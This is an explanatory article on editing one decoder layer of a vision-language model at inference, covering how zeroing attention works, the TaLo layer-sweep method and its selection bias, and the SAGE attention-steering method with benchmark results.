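# Editing one layer of a vision-language model at inference: choosing the layer, making the edit and judging the result

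## How a vision-language model is built and what it means to edit one layer

A vision-language model (VLM) is a neural network that takes images and text as input and responds in text, for example by answering "What colour is the bus?" about a photograph of a street. Most VLMs join an image encoder, which turns a picture into a grid of vectors, to a large language model, which predicts text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. The language model is a stack of a few dozen blocks called decoder layers, each of which takes the previous layer's output as input.

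In 2025 and 2026, several groups of researchers changed what a single decoder layer contributes at inference, without retraining the model. Liu, Wei and colleagues (2026) found in *Do All Individual Layers Help?* that switching off part of one layer sometimes raises accuracy on a particular kind of question. But "switching off a layer" can mean several operations with very different effects.

### From image to tokens

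The standard design has three parts: an encoder, a language model, and a connector between them. LLaVA, a family of open-weight models (anyone can download the weights), shows it at its simplest. The encoder cuts the image into square patches and produces a feature vector for each. The connector converts those vectors to the width that the language model uses for words. In the original LLaVA, the subject of *Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023), the connector was a single matrix:

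H_v = W · Z_v

Here Z_v holds the encoder's features and H_v holds the resulting image tokens. *Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023) introduced LLaVA-1.5, which replaces the matrix with a small two-layer network (an MLP, or multilayer perceptron). Its encoder takes images of 336 × 336 pixels.

At that resolution the encoder produces a 24 × 24 grid, or 576 tokens. LLaVA-NeXT, a later member of the family, encodes up to five such grids per image, or 2,880 tokens, according to *Don't Ask the LLM* (2026). A thirty-token question alongside 576 image tokens makes up about 5% of the sequence. The patch vectors enter the language model's context like the embedding of any other token, as *A failure of Imagination* (2026) explains for Qwen2.5-VL, so the model has no separate channel for the picture.

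Developers usually train such a model in two stages, which *Visual Instruction Tuning Aligns Modalities through Abstraction* (Palacios, Basile and colleagues, 2026) describes for several model families. They first train only the connector, so that it converts image features into a form the language model can use. They then train the language model as well, and sometimes the encoder, on questions and instructions about images. The decoder layers of a finished VLM therefore come from a model that was originally text-only.

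The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (Qwen Team, 2025) describes a newer, more complicated design. The connector compresses each 2 × 2 block of visual features into one token, and the number of tokens varies with the size of the image. The model also adds features from three intermediate levels of the encoder to the hidden states of the first three decoder layers, a scheme called DeepStack. Image information therefore enters the decoder at more than one point, and switching off attention in the second layer does not stop image features from being added there.

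Models differ in how much they rely on the extra entry points for image features. In *Interpreting DeepStack-Style Vision-Language Models*, Du, Nian and colleagues (2026) recoloured one object in a photograph and fed the altered version to either the main entry point or the later ones, over 128 such edits. In the 8B and 32B versions of Qwen3-VL, 65–74% of answers about the object's colour changed when only the main entry point received the altered picture, and none changed when only the later ones did. In the original DeepStack model, 5% changed with the main entry point and 63% with the later ones.

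Some VLMs depart further from the standard design, which puts image tokens in the same sequence as the words. Llama-3.2-Vision instead looks up image features in a separate attention step called cross-attention. Other models, the kind Hegde, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied in *Where Hallucinations Live*, replace each image patch with the nearest entry in a learned codebook, so that pictures and text share one vocabulary. Others have no encoder. *How Far Are We from Removing the Visual Encoder?* (2026) reports that the shallow decoder layers take over the visual processing in these models. An edit there would therefore interfere with processing that a LLaVA-type model finishes before its first decoder layer.

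### What a decoder layer computes

Every token, whether from the image or the text, has a running vector called the residual stream. A decoder layer changes it in two steps. Writing h for the vector on entry, Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, give the computation for the now usual type of transformer, here in slightly simpler notation:

h' = h + Attention(Norm(h))

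h'' = h' + MLP(Norm(h'))

Norm rescales the vector to keep its size under control. Each part of the layer computes an update from the normalised vector and adds it to the unnormalised one. After the last layer, the stream is the original embedding plus the sum of all the attention and MLP outputs. Deleting one term leaves the others in the sum, but every later layer then computes its terms from a slightly different input.

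Self-attention moves information between tokens. For each token i it computes a query q_i, a key k_i and a value v_i by multiplying the token's vector by three learned matrices, W_q, W_k and W_v. The match between a query and the keys determines how much weight each other token gets:

p(j | i) = exp(q_i · k_j / √d) / Σ_m exp(q_i · k_m / √d)

The attention output is the weighted average of the values, z_i = Σ_j p(j | i) v_j, multiplied by a fourth matrix, W_o. (Real models run several such "heads" in parallel and join their results.) The MLP then processes each token separately, so within a layer, a word in the question can get information from the picture only through attention.

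Most models in this literature use causal attention, in which a token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens. *SAGE* (2026) describes LLaVA-1.5, Qwen2-VL and InternVL3 this way. Since the image normally comes before the question, information flows from image to question and not back. PaliGemma2 is an exception because its image and instruction tokens can attend to each other.

To produce an answer, the model takes the final vector at the last position, normalises it and multiplies it by an output matrix, which yields one score (a logit) for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities. The model uses them to choose a token, adds it to the sequence and repeats the process. On a multiple-choice question, the result may depend on a single comparison, such as between the scores for "A" and "B".

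Information from the image can reach that last position directly from the image tokens or through the question's tokens. Salazar, Frank and colleagues (2026), in *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models*, traced both routes by activation patching: they ran a model on two pictures with the same question and copied internal values from one run into the other. When they replaced the states of the question's tokens at all layers of Qwen3-VL-4B, answers about spatial relations matched the picture the copied states came from in 98% of synthetic cases and 91% of natural ones. For these questions, the model had already moved the relevant information from the image into the question's tokens. When the task was to name an object, the answer almost always followed the image tokens, which the last position reads directly.

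When Salazar and colleagues blocked the direct route in the same experiments, the models kept their performance by using the question's tokens instead. So if ablating any layer or component leaves the score unchanged, the model can manage without it but may still use it in normal operation.

The effect of skipping a layer also depends on its depth, and differs between image and text tokens. Palacios and colleagues let image tokens skip a range of layers and blocked the text's access to the image within that range. Skipping the first six layers left average performance above 90% of the full model's, while the most damaging five-layer windows were around layer 8 in LLaVA-1.5-7B, 12 in InternVL2-8B and 16 in LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-4B. When they skipped just a few early layers for text-only inputs, performance on language tasks fell rapidly to near chance. An edit applied to every token affects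 both image and text processing, so it may still do harm in early layers that image tokens can skip with little loss.

### What zeroing the attention output does

Take a residual stream with only two numbers, and suppose that the first is the score for answering "left" and the second the score for "right". On entry to the layer it is (2, 1). Attention brings in evidence from the image and outputs (−1, 1). The MLP in this toy finds the larger number and increases it by the difference between the two. Leaving out normalisation, the layer can then behave in three ways:

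| What runs | After attention step (h') | MLP output | Leaving the layer (h'') |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole layer | (1, 2) | (0, 1) | (1, 3) |
| MLP only, attention output set to zero | (2, 1) | (1, 0) | (3, 1) |
| Nothing, whole layer skipped | (2, 1) | none | (2, 1) |

The toy model answers "right" when the layer is intact. When the attention output is set to zero, the first step leaves the vector (2, 1) unchanged, the MLP increases the lead that "left" already had, and the model answers "left". The edit corrects the answer if attention brought in misleading evidence, and otherwise makes it wrong. Skipping the whole layer also produces "left", but with a margin of 1 instead of 2, and it passes a different vector to the layers above.

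The central experiments perform the edit in the middle row. Liu and colleagues zero only the parameters of a layer's self-attention module, in the language-model part of the VLM, though they call this "bypassing" or "knocking out" the layer. The layer's MLP still runs, and the image encoder is unchanged. Hegde and colleagues get the same effect by setting the self-attention output to zero with a hook, a small function that intercepts a module's output during the run.

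The two methods give identical results. If W_v is zero, every value v_j is zero, and so is any weighted average of the values. If W_o is zero, its product with z_i is zero. Zeroing W_q and W_k makes all the attention weights equal, which changes nothing when the values are all zero. The one exception comes from the constant terms (biases) that some models add after these multiplications. A bias left on the output projection would still be added to the stream, so it has to be zeroed too.

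Other studies use similar words for different operations. When Csordás and colleagues "skip" a layer, they drop both attention and the MLP, as in the bottom row of the table. Palacios and colleagues skip layers only for the image tokens. Salazar and colleagues blocked routes with attention knockout, which stops certain tokens from attending to certain others and increases the remaining attention weights to make up the difference. A score from one of these interventions is poor evidence about the effect of another.

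Liu and colleagues chose to leave the MLP intact for an empirical reason. They report in their main text that zeroing the MLP in even one layer causes catastrophic losses and often incoherent output. The fuller experiment in their appendix shows milder effects. Performance collapsed when they edited early layers or the last one, but most middle layers tolerated the edit, though without any significant gain. The improvements they set out to study appeared only when they edited attention.

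Papers number layers differently. Hegde and colleagues count from 0, so their "layer 0" is the first decoder layer, whereas the selection formula in Liu and colleagues' paper starts at 1.

### What "training-free" means

In this field, a "training-free" method is one that does not update the VLM's weights by gradient descent, the procedure that repeatedly adjusts weights to reduce an error. Such a method can still need data, even labelled data. Liu and colleagues choose the layer with a probing set of 10, 15 or 20 questions from the target task. They measure the model's accuracy on the set, repeat the measurement with each layer's attention zeroed in turn, and keep the edit with the largest gain. At one point they call these samples unlabelled, but measuring accuracy requires the correct answers.

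The search also takes time. For a model with 32 layers and ten probing questions, it takes 33 passes over the set, or 330 answers. Liu and colleagues timed their search on the mathematics questions of one benchmark. With ten examples, it took 170 seconds, compared with 175 for LoRA, a light form of fine-tuning that trains small added matrices. With twenty examples, the search took 284 seconds and LoRA took 346. After the search, the edit adds no computation to each answer, and the user can undo it immediately because the original weights are still there.

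Methods with an adjustable edit strength require choosing that strength as well as the layer. *Textual Steering Vectors Can Improve Visual Understanding in Multimodal Large Language Models* (Gan, Fu and colleagues, 2025) describes a grid search over both. One of the paper's techniques also trains a small linear classifier to find the direction to add. The VLM's weights stay fixed, so the label still applies to the VLM, but not to every tool used with it.

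### History: earlier work on language models

The idea of editing single layers comes from research on text-only models, most of it from 2023 and 2024. Some researchers removed layers to save computation and counted a score close to the original as success. In *What Matters in Transformers?*, He, Sun and colleagues (2024) pruned half of the attention layers of Llama-3-70B and kept comparable performance. A later version of the study, *Uncovering the Redundancy in Transformers via a Unified Study of Layer Dropping* (2026), reported a 1.8% loss in performance for a 43.4% gain in speed, and found that dropping MLP layers was catastrophic. The effect also depended on the layers' position. In *Attend First, Consolidate Later* (2024), dropping attention throughout the top 30% of the model had a small effect in some cases, while starting lower down did much more harm. Some benchmarks could also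 understate the damage. Csordás and colleagues recall an experiment in which removing half of a model's layers had little effect on a test of general knowledge but a larger effect on mathematics.

A second line of work found that editing a single layer can improve a model. Sharma, Ash and Misra (2023) introduced layer-selective rank reduction (LASER) in *The Truth is in There*. Any weight matrix can be written as a sum of simple pieces ordered by size (its singular value decomposition). LASER keeps the largest pieces of one matrix in one layer and discards the rest. The researcher searches for the layer, matrix and amount of reduction that work best. On CounterFact, a set of factual questions, a reduction in a single layer raised the accuracy of the language model GPT-J from 13.3% to 24.1%. The model became slightly worse at predicting text in general, with perplexity (lower is better) rising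 from 4.8 to as much as 5.0.

LASER is the closest precedent for the VLM experiments, since discarding every component of a matrix amounts to zeroing it. But Sharma and colleagues found most of their gains in the MLP matrices of later layers and only small gains in attention, the opposite of what Liu and colleagues saw in VLMs. The models and tasks differ, and trimming a matrix is a milder change than zeroing a whole module. Still, the mismatch is a reason not to assume that a rule about where to make such edits in a language model will hold in a VLM.

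The third line added something to the stream. Gan and colleagues trace steering vectors to work on language models by Turner and by Li, each with co-authors, in 2023. The researcher finds a direction v associated with some behaviour, often by subtracting the average activation on one set of texts from the average on another, and adds it at a chosen layer with strength α:

h_new = h + αv

In the two-number example, adding v = (0, 1) with α = 2 changes (2, 1) to (2, 3), which switches the answer from "left" to "right". Unlike with zeroing, the researcher can make the edit weaker or stronger by changing α. Gan and colleagues later applied vectors from text-only models to VLMs.

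### The benchmarks

Fourteen tests recur in the experiments on VLMs. The sizes for the five multiple-choice collections at the top of the table come from Liu and colleagues, who mostly report single sub-tasks rather than whole benchmarks. These sub-tasks can be small. MMStar has 250 mathematics questions, and setting aside ten to choose the layer leaves 240, so one answer changes the score by 0.4 percentage points.

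| Benchmark | What it tests | Form of answer |
|---|---|---|
| MMStar | Six abilities, from coarse perception to mathematics, with 250 questions each | Multiple choice |
| MMBench | Perception and reasoning, in 2,974 questions | Multiple choice |
| MMMU | Specialist knowledge in 30 disciplines, with charts, maps, musical scores and other images | Multiple choice |
| ScienceQA | School science, in 21,208 questions | Multiple choice |
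| SEED-Bench | Twelve dimensions of image and related understanding, in 19,000 questions | Multiple choice |
| POPE | Whether a named object is in the picture | Yes or no |
| AMBER | Whether objects, their attributes and their relations are as the question states | Yes or no |
| CHAIR | How often captions mention objects that the picture lacks, as a share of objects (CHAIR_i) or of captions (CHAIR_s) | Free text |
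| TextVQA | Reading text that appears in photographs | Short answer |
| GQA | Objects, attributes and relations in photographs, often in several steps | Short answer |
| MMVP | Telling apart pairs of images that the CLIP encoder represents as nearly the same | Two options |
| CountBench | Counting objects | A number |
| RealWorldQA | Everyday scenes, many of them photographed from vehicles | Multiple choice or short answer |
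| CV-Bench | Counting, spatial relations, depth and distance, in 2,638 questions | Multiple choice |

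## Finding the layer by switching off each one in turn

A model with 32 decoder layers has only 32 places for a single-layer edit, so the simplest way to find a useful one is to try them all. This search is called a layer sweep. Liu and colleagues use it in TaLo (Task-Adaptive Layer Knockout), their method for choosing which layer to zero on a given task. A sweep takes little compute and requires no theory of what each layer does. But if a researcher tries many layers on only a few questions, one of them will probably seem to help by chance.

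### The TaLo procedure

The user picks a task, such as the mathematics questions in MMStar, and draws a probing set of N = 10, 15 or 20 questions, which stay out of the final test. Write f for the unedited model, f^(ℓ) for the same model with the attention of layer ℓ zeroed, and D for the probing set. With the details that Liu and colleagues give in their supplement, the procedure is:

1. Measure the accuracy of f on D. If it is 100%, discard D and draw another set, because no edit could improve on it.
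2. For each layer ℓ from 1 to L, zero its attention, measure accuracy on D again, and compute the gain Δ_ℓ = Acc(f^(ℓ), D) − Acc(f, D).
3. If a single layer has the largest gain and the gain is positive, choose that layer.
4. If several layers tie for first place, or no layer has a positive gain, add N/2 examples and measure again. If that does not settle the matter, add another N/4.
5. If there is still no single winner, choose the highest-numbered of the remaining candidates.
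6. Keep the chosen layer's attention at zero for every later question of that task.

Each layer's gain is its edited score minus the same baseline, so ranking layers by gain gives the same order as ranking them by edited score. The baseline matters only for deciding whether the best edit improves the score.

Suppose the unedited model answers four of ten questions correctly. Zeroing layer 6 or layer 11 raises that to six, and zeroing any other layer gives five at most. The two leading layers are tied with a gain of 20 points, so TaLo adds five questions. The model gets four of these right with layer 6 zeroed and three with layer 11 zeroed. TaLo therefore chooses layer 6, with a total of ten correct answers out of fifteen against nine for layer 11.

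Ties like this are hard to avoid because ten questions allow only eleven possible scores for 32 layers. If the unedited model already answers nine of ten correctly, every layer that helps ties at a gain of ten points. The tie-break in step 5 therefore matters more than its place at the end of the procedure suggests. Liu and colleagues say they prefer the highest-numbered layer "to ensure robustness" and cite earlier work on the redundancy of deep layers in language models. Since the rule uses no information about the task, it looks like a choice of the edit least likely to do harm.

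Discarding the probing sets that the unedited model answers perfectly has a smaller effect. The model looks slightly worse on the remaining sets than it is on the whole task, which slightly inflates the measured gains. A model that is right 70% of the time gets all ten examples right in about 3% of sets, and a model that is right 35% of the time almost never does. Liu and colleagues concentrate on tasks where the model performs poorly, so they can have discarded only a few sets.

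A sweep of a 32-layer model needs 33 answers per example, so twenty examples take 660 answers. If both rounds of tie-breaking are necessary and cover all the layers, the set grows to 35 examples and the total to 1,155 answers. On MMStar's instance-reasoning questions, Liu and colleagues report that the search took 133 seconds with ten examples and 289 seconds with twenty, compared with 206 and 406 seconds for LoRA fine-tuning.

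Testing every pair of layers would take far more computation, because 32 layers make 496 pairs. Liu and colleagues instead kept the best single layer zeroed and tried zeroing each of the others as well. They found little or no further gain, and for some tasks no suitable second layer. They took this as a sign that interfering layers are rare.

TaLo needs answers for its probing examples, so someone with only a stream of new images could not run it. Liu and colleagues include the answers in their formal definition of the probing set, but they call the examples unlabelled when they place TaLo within test-time adaptation, where methods typically adjust a model using only the inputs it receives. Ten labelled examples are easy to obtain for most tasks, but needing them makes few-shot fine-tuning the natural comparison, and Liu and colleagues include it.

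### How many tasks seem to have an interfering layer

Sweeps over whole tasks motivated TaLo. Liu and colleagues zeroed the attention of each layer of LLaVA-Next in turn and measured the change in accuracy on the tasks of MMMU, a benchmark of university-level questions. Zeroing some layer raised accuracy by more than 5% on 54.1% of the tasks for LLaVA-Next and 75.6% for Qwen-VL. The Qwen-VL figure may not come from MMMU alone, because the sentence that reports it refers to "other models and datasets". Liu and colleagues call a layer whose removal helps a task a task-interfering layer, and they take these percentages as direct evidence that such layers exist.

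Each task has few questions. *MMMU* (Yue, Ni and colleagues, 2023) divides its questions into 30 subjects in six disciplines. Liu and colleagues used the validation set, which has 900 questions, 30 per subject. One question is therefore worth 3.3 percentage points of a subject's score, and two more correct answers (6.7 points) are enough to pass a five-point threshold.

The threshold might be lower still. Liu and colleagues define a layer's score as the difference between two accuracies, which suggests percentage points, but their heatmap caption describes a percentage change. If "5%" means a twentieth of the model's original accuracy, one extra correct answer meets the threshold on any subject where the model starts below about 67%.

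It is also unclear what counted as a task. The 54.1% cannot be a share of the 30 subjects, since 16 would be 53.3% and 17 would be 56.7%. The smallest total that gives 54.1% is 37, with 20 successes. Liu and colleagues may have reached 37 by counting the 30 subjects, the six disciplines and the overall score together, but they do not confirm this. If they counted that way, the same questions contributed to the percentage several times.

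### What chance alone would produce

Both percentages are for the best of many layers and were measured on the same questions used to choose that layer, so they can be misleading.

Suppose that zeroing a layer has no effect on a model's real ability at a task, but disturbs it enough to change two of its ten answers between right and wrong. Each change is equally likely to go in either direction. Both answers improve with probability 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4, and the edit then shows a gain of 20 points. If 32 layers behave this way independently of each other, the probability that at least one of them shows the gain is

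1 − 0.75^32 ≈ 0.9999

On average, eight of the 32 layers would show it, and only about one sweep in a thousand would produce a single winner. Almost every search would go to the tie-breaking rounds, where TaLo would choose among useless edits.

Similarly, if an edit changes two of the 30 answers in an MMMU subject at random, it gains two correct answers one time in four, just enough to pass a five-point threshold. Among 32 independent layers, at least one would almost certainly pass, so close to 100% of tasks would appear to have an interfering layer.

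Real layers are not independent. They all face the same questions, and a question on which the model is nearly undecided can change under many different edits. Neighbouring layers may also do similar work. A sweep over 32 layers therefore gives luck fewer than 32 separate chances, but it does not need many:

| Number of independent layers | Chance that at least one gains two answers |
|---|---|
| 1 | 25% |
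| 3 | 58% |
| 5 | 76% |
| 10 | 94% |
| 32 | 99.99% |

The results for three and five layers are close to the reported 54.1% and 75.6%, but the match means little in itself because Liu and colleagues do not report how many answers each edit changed. Luck would have a larger effect if the edits changed more answers, and a smaller one if they did real damage, as many do. Still, luck could produce percentages of this size without any interfering layers, so the percentages alone are weak evidence that such layers exist.

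When a researcher scores several models on limited data and keeps the best, the winner's measured score tends to exceed its true score. McLatchie and Vehtari (2023) call the difference selection-induced bias in *Efficient estimation and correction of selection-induced bias with order statistics*. The bias tends to grow with the number of candidates, but it is negligible when one candidate is much better than the rest, even if the risk of choosing the wrong one is not small. In simulations from *Valuing Winners* (2026), a study of selection in randomised experiments, the bias is likewise largest with small samples, noisy measurements and near-ties, and a sweep over 32 layers with ten questions has all three.

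McLatchie and Vehtari separate this bias from a second error, in which the researcher selects a candidate that is actually worse than the best available. Fresh test questions remove the bias from the reported score and can reveal a bad choice, but they don't improve the choice. Liu and colleagues evaluate TaLo's chosen edits on questions outside the probing set, so its test results do not have the inflation that affects the 54.1% figure.

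Searching through many layers can turn up effects that are due to chance. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recalls a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found places in its brain that seemed to respond to the emotions in the pictures, because it tested a great many places without correcting for the number of tests. The paper reproduces the effect in a language model with random, untrained weights. It feeds 300 film reviews through the network and tests every combination of layer and principal component (a main direction of variation in the activations) for a correlation with the review's sentiment. Some combinations are significant at the usual 5% level, though the network has learned nothing about sentiment.

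A heatmap of layers against tasks has the same structure as that grid, so looking for its brightest cells is the same uncorrected search. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends comparing each finding with a null model, a system built so that the effect cannot be there. For a layer sweep, a suitable null would be an edit that disturbs the model about as much as zeroing does but is unrelated to what the layer computes. If such edits also appeared to help half of the tasks, that would be enough to explain the 54.1%. A simpler check is to choose each task's best layer on half of its questions and count how many tasks still gain more than 5% on the other half. Liu and colleagues report neither check for their percentages. Their project page does include a control with shuffled task labels, but it tests the similarity between tasks, not the size of the gains.

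### When no layer stands out

A sweep also needs a rule for when to leave the model unedited, and Liu and colleagues give conflicting rules in their main text and supplement. In the main text, they say they keep the original model if no layer shows a "statistically significant sensitivity peak". In the supplement, they say they choose the highest-numbered candidate if two rounds of extra examples produce no unique winner, even when no layer had a positive gain. A task with no interfering layer would therefore still get an edit under the supplement's rule, probably to a late layer.

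It is unclear from the results which rule they followed. One of their tables marks a task for which the search found no layer, which fits the main text, but that entry is for an edit other than zeroing. Several entries for TaLo itself show a change of exactly 0.0 on the test questions, which could mean either that TaLo edited no layer or that it edited one and the gains and losses cancelled out.

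The main text doesn't specify a significance test, and an edit would almost never pass an ordinary one on so little data. The sign test, a natural choice, uses only the answers that changed. If an edit has no real effect, each changed answer is equally likely to have improved or worsened, so the probability that k changes are all improvements is 1/2^k. For one layer chosen in advance, five improvements and no losses would pass the usual 5% level, because 1/32 is about 3%, but on ten questions that is already a gain of 50 percentage points.

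A sweep tests 32 layers, so the threshold has to be stricter. The standard Bonferroni correction divides 5% by the number of tests, which leaves 0.16%. Ten improvements with no losses meet that threshold, with a probability of 0.10%, but nine don't, at 0.20%. With a ten-question probing set, the unedited model would have to get every question wrong and the edited model every question right. The correction is too severe for layers that behave alike, but even if the 32 layers amounted to five independent ones, an edit would need seven improvements and no losses. Read literally, the rule in the main text would therefore leave nearly every model unedited. Since Liu and colleagues report edits for most tasks, they must have used a looser standard.

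A user who wants the best available guess can still reasonably choose the layer with the highest score, even if that score isn't significant, as long as a wrong guess would do little harm and the user will test the choice on separate questions. But the sweep alone isn't enough evidence to call that layer "task-interfering".

### Resampling the probing set

Liu and colleagues used a bootstrap test, a standard way to see how much a result depends on the sample, to check whether the choice of layer was luck. They repeated the selection on 50 resampled probing sets for each of two MMStar tasks, mathematics and instance reasoning, with 10, 15 and 20 examples. The chosen layers clustered in one part of the network for each task, and that part differed between the two tasks. The researchers conclude that TaLo locates a stable region of interference specific to each task.

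If every search picked one of the 32 layers at random, each layer would be picked in one or two of the 50 repetitions on average. A tight cluster is therefore evidence against this explanation, the simplest sceptical one. The difference between the tasks is also evidence against the idea that TaLo merely finds layers the model can always do without, since those would be the same for both tasks.

The strength of this evidence depends on where the resampled questions came from, which Liu and colleagues do not specify. If they drew each set afresh from a large pool, a layer that kept winning must have had a high score across the pool. If they resampled the same ten questions with replacement, clusters would appear even with pure noise. Suppose zeroing layer 6 corrected the answers to two of those ten questions by luck and spoiled none. A resample would miss both questions with probability 0.8^10,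 or about 11%, so layer 6 would show a gain in about 89% of resamples. Even drawing fresh sets from a large pool could not rule out luck in the benchmark itself, because MMStar has 250 questions per task, and a layer that does well on those 250 by chance will keep winning on samples from them.

Repeated selections can also agree on a region of layers without agreeing on a single layer. The scale on the histograms of chosen layers runs to about 30 selections out of 50, so a large share of the repetitions appear to have chosen a layer other than the most common one. This matters because TaLo zeroes exactly one layer, and zeroing its neighbour may have a different effect.

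A stable choice also doesn't imply a benefit. The same layer could win every time by a small margin, or because zeroing it pushes the model towards an answer letter that is common in the data. In both tasks tested, the chosen edit also raised LLaVA-Next's score on separate questions. A bootstrap would be more informative on coarse perception and logical reasoning, the two MMStar tasks where TaLo chose layer 1 and the score on separate questions fell. It might show whether those choices were due to chance in a small sample or whether the sweep consistently selects a harmful edit. The test concerns only which layer TaLo picks, so it doesn't change the 54.1% and 75.6% figures.

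### Larger probing sets

More examples would reduce the noise. Suppose an edit switches one answer in five between right and wrong and raises true accuracy by five points. On ten questions, the measured gain has a standard deviation of about 14 points, nearly three times the effect. With 20 questions it is about 10 points, and with 500 it is 2. A sweep with ten or twenty questions can find a layer whose removal greatly improves performance on a task, but it will often miss one whose removal adds a few points.

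*TELL-TALE* (Naim, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) describes almost the same search for text-only models, using 500 to 1,500 labelled examples. The method, TALE, removes each layer in turn, attention and MLP together, and keeps the removal that gives the highest accuracy. It then repeats the sweep on the shortened model until accuracy falls too far. A full search took roughly one to three hours on a single A100 processor, compared with a few minutes for TaLo.

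Naim and colleagues also tested how the choice of layers depends on the number of examples. For Qwen2.5-7B on ARC-Easy, a set of simple science questions, TALE removed layers 22, 27 and 28 when it used 100 examples, and layers 19, 22 and 28 when it used 500. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, two of the five chosen layers changed between 100 and 500 examples. For Llama-3.1-8B on ARC-Easy, one of the five changed between 200 and 500. Every choice was the same with 1,000 examples as with 500.

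Some choices were stable. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, TALE removed only layer 3 from Llama-3.1-8B and only layer 19 from Qwen2.5-7B at every size Naim and colleagues tried. Removing Llama's layer raised accuracy on a harder subset of those problems from 39% to 59%. A gain of 20 points takes far fewer examples to distinguish from noise than a gain of two or three, which fits McLatchie and Vehtari's observation that selection does little harm when one candidate is clearly best.

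TALE is only loosely comparable to TaLo, because it removes whole layers from text-only models and its smallest set of examples was five times the size of TaLo's largest. But if 100 examples can be too few to determine which layers to remove, a choice based on ten or twenty is provisional unless the gain is very large.

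## Choosing the layer from measurements inside the model

Sweeping the layers on ten questions takes little compute, but chance can determine which layer scores best. The alternative is to measure something about each layer while the model runs and choose a layer from those measurements before looking at the test answers, so the resulting score has no selection bias. The hard part is finding a measurement that predicts where an edit will help.

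### Attention that ignores the question

In *SAGE*, Song and Yoo choose a layer by how it attends to the image. They start from attention sinks, tokens that draw a large share of attention whether or not they are relevant. They showed a VLM one photograph and asked for the price of an espresso, the time, and a description of the scene. In the middle layers, attention moved to the menu board for the price and the wall clock for the time, and spread out for the description. In the early and final layers, it stayed on nearly the same few regions each time.

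Their edit pushes one layer's attention towards a chosen region of the image. A separate vision model marks the region. CLIP scores each patch by its similarity to the question, while the other two models they tried, ViT and DINOv3, mark whatever stands out in the picture and never receive the question. The edit then changes the layer's attention score a_i for each image token i, before the softmax:

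a_i' = a_i + 5 if token i is inside the region

a_i' = a_i − 2 if token i is outside it

Scores for text tokens stay the same. Attention to a token inside the region, relative to one outside, rises by a factor of e^7, or about 1,100. If a layer spread its image attention evenly over 576 tokens, a region of 48 tokens would go from 8% of that attention to 99%. This edit concentrates a layer's attention on one region, whereas zeroing removes it, so the best layer for one edit may not be the best for the other.

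Song and Yoo use two measures to choose the layer, and neither requires knowing the correct answers. The first measures how much the most-attended image tokens overlap when the model is asked different questions about the same image. For each question, they take the 5% of image tokens that receive the most attention. For each pair of questions, they then divide the number of tokens in both sets by the number in at least one of the two sets. With 576 image tokens, each set has about 29. If two sets share 20 tokens, the overlap is 20/38, or about 0.53.

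The second measure is spectral concentration. Song and Yoo stack the attention scores from many questions and decoding steps into a matrix, one row per case, and compute its singular values σ_1, σ_2 and so on, from largest to smallest. The measure is the share of the total that the largest one accounts for:

ρ_1 = σ_1² / Σ_j σ_j²

If every row has the same pattern, ρ_1 is 1. If three questions each draw attention to a different one of three tokens, with scores (3, 0, 0), (0, 3, 0) and (0, 0, 3), ρ_1 is 1/3. But adding 10 to all nine scores raises ρ_1 from 0.33 to 0.98 without changing the attention weights, because softmax depends only on the differences between scores in a row. A layer with large average scores could therefore appear to have a sink when it has none.

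Among the layers of LLaVA-1.5 that Song and Yoo examined, both measures were lowest at layer 24, counting from 0. They chose this layer before running any benchmark. The two measures correlate at 0.89 to 0.94 across layers, so their agreement supports the choice less than agreement between independent measures would.

The choice is also hard to reconcile with the rest of the argument. If the edit works by repairing sinks, it should help most where they are strongest, but Song and Yoo chose the layer where they are weakest. A better rationale might be that if a layer's attention already follows the question, later layers use that attention. Layer 24 is also the 25th of 32 layers, and Song and Yoo group it with the "final" layers, where attention is supposed to ignore the question.

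### What the fixed layer gained

Song and Yoo compared editing layer 24 of LLaVA-1.5-7B with leaving the model unedited, with editing the best layer for each benchmark, and with a control in which they replaced the marked region with random image tokens. The control used the same layer, strength and number of tokens.

| Benchmark | Unedited | Layer 24, random region | Layer 24 | Best layer per benchmark |
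|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextVQA | 44.0 | 43.1 | 54.6 | 55.4 |
| GQA | 57.1 | 57.0 | 62.3 | 62.8 |
| POPE (accuracy) | 72.7 | 72.1 | 73.1 | 73.6 |
| ScienceQA | 68.1 | 68.0 | 68.6 | 68.6 |
| MMVP (single images) | 67.0 | 66.7 | 67.2 | 68.1 |
| MMVP (pairs) | 35.6 | 35.2 | 35.7 | 37.8 |

Song and Yoo chose each layer in the best-layer column by its score on the same benchmark, so the column is an upper bound on what any fixed layer can score, and it has the selection bias of any sweep. Every headline score in their larger set of experiments is also a maximum of this kind, and the best layer varies considerably. For LLaVA-1.5-13B with CLIP regions, it was layer 3 on POPE, 17 on TextVQA and 26 on MMVP. On the original version of MMVP, layer 18 was best when images were scored singly and layer 6 when they were scored in pairs.

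Editing layer 24 gave 93% of the gain from editing the best layer on TextVQA and 91% on GQA. These are the most convincing gains in the paper because no benchmark answer influenced the choice of layer. On MMVP pairs, editing the best layer gained 2.2 points, but editing layer 24 gained only 0.1. Song and Yoo also tested visual contrastive decoding, an established method for reducing hallucination, under the same conditions. It scored 50.8 on TextVQA and 59.5 on GQA, below the fixed-layer edit on both.

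Directing attention to a random region left every benchmark score slightly below the unedited score, so the gain depends on where the edit directs attention. But TextVQA fell by only 0.9 points, even though the edit sent most of the layer's image attention to arbitrary places. The model apparently depends little on the image information layer 24 normally uses, and it scores higher when a second vision model directs that layer's attention to a useful region. Some of the improvement may therefore come from the second model's information.

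This control tests the choice of region but not the choice of layer. To test the layer, Song and Yoo would have to compare layer 24 with a layer picked at random, or with one where the sinks are strong. Their experiments on pairs of layers suggest that many choices would have worked about as well. On TextVQA, pairs of middle layers averaged 62.0%, pairs of final layers 62.4%, and mixed pairs 62.6%.

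Very early layers were the exception. Pairs of these layers averaged 19.2%, and sets of three averaged 2.4%. Editing layers 1, 2 and 3 together gave 1.1%. These large drops came from editing several layers at once, and a single early edit can be harmless, as the POPE result for layer 3 shows. Still, much of the sink measures' benefit may come from avoiding the first few layers.

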